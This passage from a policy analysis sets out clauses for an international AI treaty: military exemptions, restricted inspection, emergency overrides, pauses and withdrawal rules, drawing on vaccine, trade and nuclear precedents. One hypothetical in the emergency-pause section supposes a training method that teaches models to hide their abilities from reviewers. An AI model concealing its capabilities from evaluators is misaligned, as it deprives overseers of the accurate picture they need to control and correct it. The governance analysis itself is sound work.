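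An exemption that ends on transfer resembles the rule for submarine fuel. It would stop the laboratory from passing the defence model to a company without approval. The rule should also count training the laboratory's science model on the defence model's answers as a transfer, because this can pass on some abilities without anyone moving the weights. Even then, the rule would apply too late to prevent theft, so it can only supplement another rule.

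Restricted inspection is probably the best basis for a treaty. The international team could count the chips, measure the outgoing connection, watch a practice attack on the weights and see the results of containment tests without reading the ministry's data. The two models share a building, and probably staff and storage, so the team would have to examine much of this for the science run anyway. The real drawback is that State A alone would judge whether the defence model could help someone kill large numbers of people, which leaves one of the three core questions to a government reviewing itself.

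The treaty could combine restricted inspection with a ceiling and a transfer rule:

> This treaty applies to every frontier training run under a member's jurisdiction or control, whoever pays for it or owns the computers. If a member declares a run to be military, inspectors may verify its compute, its containment and the security of the weights, but may not examine classified data. A military model with less than 10^26 FLOP of total training compute needs only a declaration. This exemption ends if anyone outside the armed forces receives the model or trains another model on its outputs.

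Under this clause, the defence run needs approval from both the national and the international regulator. The official who gives State A's approval should report to its parliament rather than to the defence ministry, though this would change little in a one-party state.

If State A's parliament rejected the clause, drafters could raise the ceiling to 10^27 FLOP. The ministry would then only have to declare the laboratory's run, but a military run as large as the State A firm's would still need both approvals. This is a better concession than exempting all military runs, because inspectors can check a run's size more easily than its purpose.

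## Providing for emergencies and withdrawal

State A may accept all these rules and later want to carry out a training run that the international body has refused. It could respond in four ways, each of which would leave a different part of the treaty in force.

| Act | What State A does | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Permits one run despite the refusal | All other duties, including inspection of that run |
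| Suspension | Stops asking for international approval for a time | Membership, and any duties the suspension doesn't cover |
| Security exception | Lets the run start and argues afterwards that national security justified it | All duties, though State A denies that they applied |
| Withdrawal | Leaves the treaty after a period of notice | Only the duties that the treaty extends beyond the exit |

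### Britain's temporary vaccine authorisation

On 2 December 2020 Britain became the first Western country to authorise a Covid-19 vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech. It had left the EU in January, but EU medicines law applied there until the end of the year. Brodies' *The mechanics of medicines regulation* explains that under this law only the European Medicines Agency (EMA) could license such a vaccine. The British regulator, the MHRA, used an exception instead. According to the UK government's *COVID-19 vaccine authorised by medicines regulator*, EU law let national regulators authorise temporary supply to meet a public health need, and Britain had put this into its own law as Regulation 174.

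MHRA's *Conditions of Authorisation for COVID-19 Vaccine Pfizer/BioNTech (Regulation 174)* (2020) limited the authorisation to identified batches and required separate approval for each further batch. The companies had to admit inspectors and promptly hand over new data on risks and benefits. Supplying the vaccine for any other use, or breaking a condition, made the supply unauthorised.

The EMA granted conditional authorisation on 21 December, so the exception let Britain authorise the vaccine 19 days earlier. But the temporary permission had no fixed end date, and Britain was still using it in autumn 2021, as MHRA's *Regulatory approval of Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine for COVID-19* (2021) shows.

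An AI treaty could adopt the same limits on quantity and use, and add an expiry date. The case for letting one country act alone is weaker for AI. When Britain authorised the vaccine, the EMA had not refused it but was still deciding, and the people who took the risk were mostly in Britain, whereas a stolen AI model could hurt people anywhere.

### Suspension and security exceptions

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It let either side withdraw on three months' notice but had no clause on suspension. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its participation anyway, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty. It said it would keep to the warhead limits but refused inspections, so the United States could no longer check compliance on the ground. Leaving suspension out of an AI treaty would therefore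 not prevent a state from suspending, but a clause on it could at least require that state to keep admitting inspectors.

The best-known security exception, in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". Governments long disagreed about whether anyone else could review a government's use of the exception.

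A WTO panel first ruled on this question in April 2019. Ukraine had complained that Russia was restricting Ukrainian goods in transit to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia replied that its security was at stake and that the panel had no power to examine the matter. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, also argued that each government judges its own security.

The panel disagreed. It held that whether an emergency exists is a question of fact, and that political or economic differences between countries are not enough to create one. A government may decide for itself what its security requires, but it must act in good faith, and the measure must have a plausible connection to the emergency. Russia still won, because the conflict with Ukraine since 2014 was plainly an emergency and the restrictions were plausibly related to it.

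This test would rule out the argument that State A needed a model because State B's firms were catching up, but enforcing the test is harder. In December 2022 WTO panels rejected the United States' claim that national security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the defunct Appellate Body and kept the tariffs.

Delay is an even bigger problem. Ukraine waited about 31 months between its complaint and the panel's report. In that time, the State A firm could complete nine training runs. An AI treaty should therefore reject any security argument that a government first raises after training has begun. State A would have to declare the emergency beforehand, while inspectors can still record what the firm does.

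### Withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised that member's supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and state what those events are, according to ESIL's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* *NPT Withdrawal*, by Bunn and Rhinelander, explains that the notice was meant to give the Council time to deal with any threat to peace.

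North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, citing a military exercise and alleging that inspectors were biased, but suspended the notice a day before it took effect. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002. According to Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), it revived the old notice on 10 January 2003 and argued that only one day of the three-month notice period remained, giving the UN Security Council one day's notice.

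Most governments that accept North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty date it to 10 April 2003, when a fresh three-month notice would have run out, but the treaty's members have never formally settled the question. The Acronym Institute reports that China and Russia blocked an American-led attempt to agree a Security Council statement. North Korea separated plutonium from used fuel that inspectors had been guarding and tested its first bomb in 2006, after which the Council imposed sanctions. It has now carried out six tests and probably has dozens of warheads. AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) reports that the country's UN envoy repeated in May 2026 that the treaty did not bind it.

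Drafters can stop a state from counting time served under a retracted notice by requiring any new notice to restart the full waiting period. The Council's paralysis is harder to fix. The consequences of leaving should follow automatically, because a vote would let the departing state's allies block them. Expelling inspectors should have the same consequences as giving notice, since North Korea expelled its inspectors ten days before it announced its withdrawal.

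#### How much notice

MIRI's November 2025 draft requires 12 months' notice before a member withdraws. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre. The members would need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Four months is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites.

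The length matters less than what State A may do during the notice. Suppose the international body has refused the State A run and State A gives notice on day 0:

| Notice period | Run ends, if the approval duty stops on day 0 | Run ends, if the duty lasts until the exit |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Day 100, ten days after the exit | Day 190 |
| 4 months | Day 100, about 20 days before the exit | About day 220 |
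| 12 months | Day 100, about nine months before the exit | Day 465 |

All duties have to continue until the exit. If they stopped on the day of the notice, a long notice period would make matters worse, because State A could finish three runs in 12 months while the other members were still waiting for their own approvals.

A short notice period can also end inspections before a run that both reviewers have approved is finished. If State A gives 90 days' notice on the day training starts, inspectors leave ten days before the run ends. The firm can still perform 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, more than the threshold for a review. An approval should lapse on the day State A withdraws unless it lets the inspectors stay until the run ends.

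State A must still get approval for training runs in the 12 months after it gives notice, but it could use that time to build another data centre and fill it with chips, ready to start training on day 366. Other members should therefore stop supplying it with advanced chips on the day it gives notice. This would hurt a state that buys its chips abroad much more than one that designs its own.

#### Duties after the exit

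Scher and colleagues go much further in the November draft. During the 12 months, the departing state must help the other members ensure that it cannot train dangerous models afterwards. It must remove from its territory, or destroy, its equipment for making advanced chips and every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Once it has left, it could also face "protective actions", ranging from sanctions to, as a last resort, cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres.

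Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at around $500,000, so the State A firm alone would have to give up $15.6 billion worth of chips. A government that leaves because it believes its supreme interests are in danger is unlikely to hand over the machines it wants to use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, citing North Korea. They mention stronger measures that the draft leaves out, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters. These would work only if both countries installed them while they still trusted the agreement.

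A more modest rule could attach duties to particular items, as American nuclear agreements do with fuel. Chips bought under a consent clause would stay subject to it. Models trained with international approval would keep their security standards, and inspectors could check them once a year. The Energy Charter Treaty has a similar clause, which protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a member leaves. Italy left in 2016 and still faced new claims afterwards. Investors could take Italy to arbitration, but an AI body would need State A to let its inspectors in.

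The remaining members also need rights. If State A leaves and State B must then give 12 months' notice of its own, State A has a year's head start. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 avoided this because one member's notice ended the treaty for all of them. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits ended for every member two years later. An AI treaty could instead let any member leave on the same day as State A if it gives notice within 30 days of State A's notice. That protects State B without ending the treaty for members that want to keep it.

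#### Relaxing the limits

A government is less likely to leave if it can expect the rules to change when the danger does. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses cover only a member that wants to leave early.

Finke assumes a cap on training compute and asks when members should raise it. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't show whether training has become safer, and developers could spend the time preparing to race. The members could wait for a period without AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident. A council of experts could judge progress in safety research more accurately, though governments might not accept its view of which risks matter.

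Finke therefore recommends starting with limits that last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. If the members can't agree on those conditions, they may extend the limits by two years or end them. Dual-key approval needs this less than a cap does, because reviewers can already approve a large run that is safe. But its thresholds and grounds for refusal will become outdated, and a review every two years would give a dissatisfied government another option besides invoking the emergency clause.

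### American seabed mining outside the Authority

Withdrawal rules do not bind a government that never joined. The United States is not a member of the International Seabed Authority, which normally has to approve mining in international waters. A 1980 American law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore and mine there. In April 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up licensing, and The Metals Company applied within days. China objected that the order violated international law.

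The American route has moved quickly. On 21 January 2026, NOAA issued a rule that combines the review of exploration licences and mining permits (NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining*). *The Metals Company's seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone* reports that NOAA found the company's combined application fully compliant on 28 April and later certified a separate application to explore about 122,000 km² of seafloor. Conservation groups sued in September because NOAA had not published the documents behind that certification (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)).

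The Metals Company expected a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). If NOAA grants the permit, commercial mining in international waters could begin without the Authority's approval. Other companies are following. Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) announced on 4 December that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant.

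The Metals Company remains in both systems because its subsidiaries still hold exploration contracts from the Authority. An AI treaty could prevent this by cancelling all of a corporate group's approvals if any company in the group trains a frontier model without approval. This would deter a firm with data centres in several member states, but it would have little effect on a firm that trained only in a large country outside the treaty. The treaty would be much less useful without that country anyway.

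### Emergency power to stop runs

An emergency may also require less training. Suppose testers discover that a common training method teaches models to hide their abilities from reviewers. Ten firms may be using it in runs that both reviewers have approved.

In MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of the clusters the body monitors and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would pose a security risk. The changes last 30 days and then need the Executive Council's approval to continue. The technical body can also pause a run, or a whole class of runs, for as long as it thinks necessary. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so either government could cancel a pause that affected its own firms.

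An AI treaty with a wider council could let the head of the secretariat pause a class of runs for up to 30 days, and require a majority to extend it. The time limit matters because such an order rests on evidence about other models. If all ten firms had clusters like State A's, 30 idle days would cost them up to $7.2 billion.

### Designing an override

If State A can easily override the international body's refusals, they are only advice, but if State A has no way to override them, it may decline to join the treaty or openly break it the first time a refusal matters.

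In the earlier example, State A's regulator alone lets through 20% of dangerous runs, and the two reviewers together let through 12%. Let j be the chance that State A joins and obeys the treaty, and q the share of refusals that it overrides. On average, the share of dangerous runs that go ahead is

20% − j × (1 − q) × 8%.

Suppose that j is 0.4 without an override clause and 0.8 with one. Without the clause, 16.8% of dangerous runs go ahead. With it, the share falls to 15.2% if State A overrides a quarter of refusals, but rises to 18.4% if it overrides three quarters. The clause reduces the share as long as State A overrides fewer than half of refusals. These figures assume that State A overrides refusals at random, but it would probably override those on its largest and most valuable runs.

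Drafters therefore have to make overrides possible but unattractive:

| Who may declare the emergency | Evidence and notice | Limit | Rights of other members | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A alone | None | None | None | The second key becomes advisory |
| State A alone | Written evidence to all members before training starts | 14 days and 10^26 FLOP | Inspect the run and withhold chips if a panel rejects the claim | The run may finish before the panel rules |
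| State A, if a panel agrees within 72 hours | Full evidence to the panel | 30 days | Inspect the run | State A may have to reveal intelligence |
| Two thirds of the council | Full evidence to the council | Set by the council | Vote on it | Rivals can block a genuine emergency |
| Nobody | None | No override | None needed | State A may leave or cheat |

A limit in days should be paired with a cap on compute. In 30 days the State A firm could perform 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about 25 times the compute used to train GPT-4, and with three renewals it could finish the run. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would require the firm to stop within six days.

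That is too little to train a new frontier model, but it could be enough to adapt an existing one to a particular task, such as finding the flaws that attackers are using against hospitals. A 100-day training run would be too slow to help much with an attack already in progress.

The second design in the table, with the panel ruling during training, is probably the best compromise:

> A member may permit further training of an approved model without international approval if the training is needed to counter a specific danger to life that has already begun. Before training starts, the member must send its evidence to all members and admit inspectors. The training may not exceed 10^26 FLOP or 14 days, and a member may use this article once in 12 months. A panel rules on the claim within 72 hours, and training stops if the panel rejects it. The member may use the resulting model only against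 the declared danger.

If State A continued its run after the panel had rejected its claim, other members could withhold chips until it sealed the model. They should not get a right to an unapproved run of their own, because that would permit a second dangerous run, even though governments might like such a reciprocal penalty.

The emergency clause can't help a government that believes a rival outside the treaty is about to gain a decisive lead. That government wants a full training run lasting months, so a short emergency permission won't be enough. It would have to persuade the council to relax the rules or give notice of withdrawal, and the other members would then know what it intended before training began.
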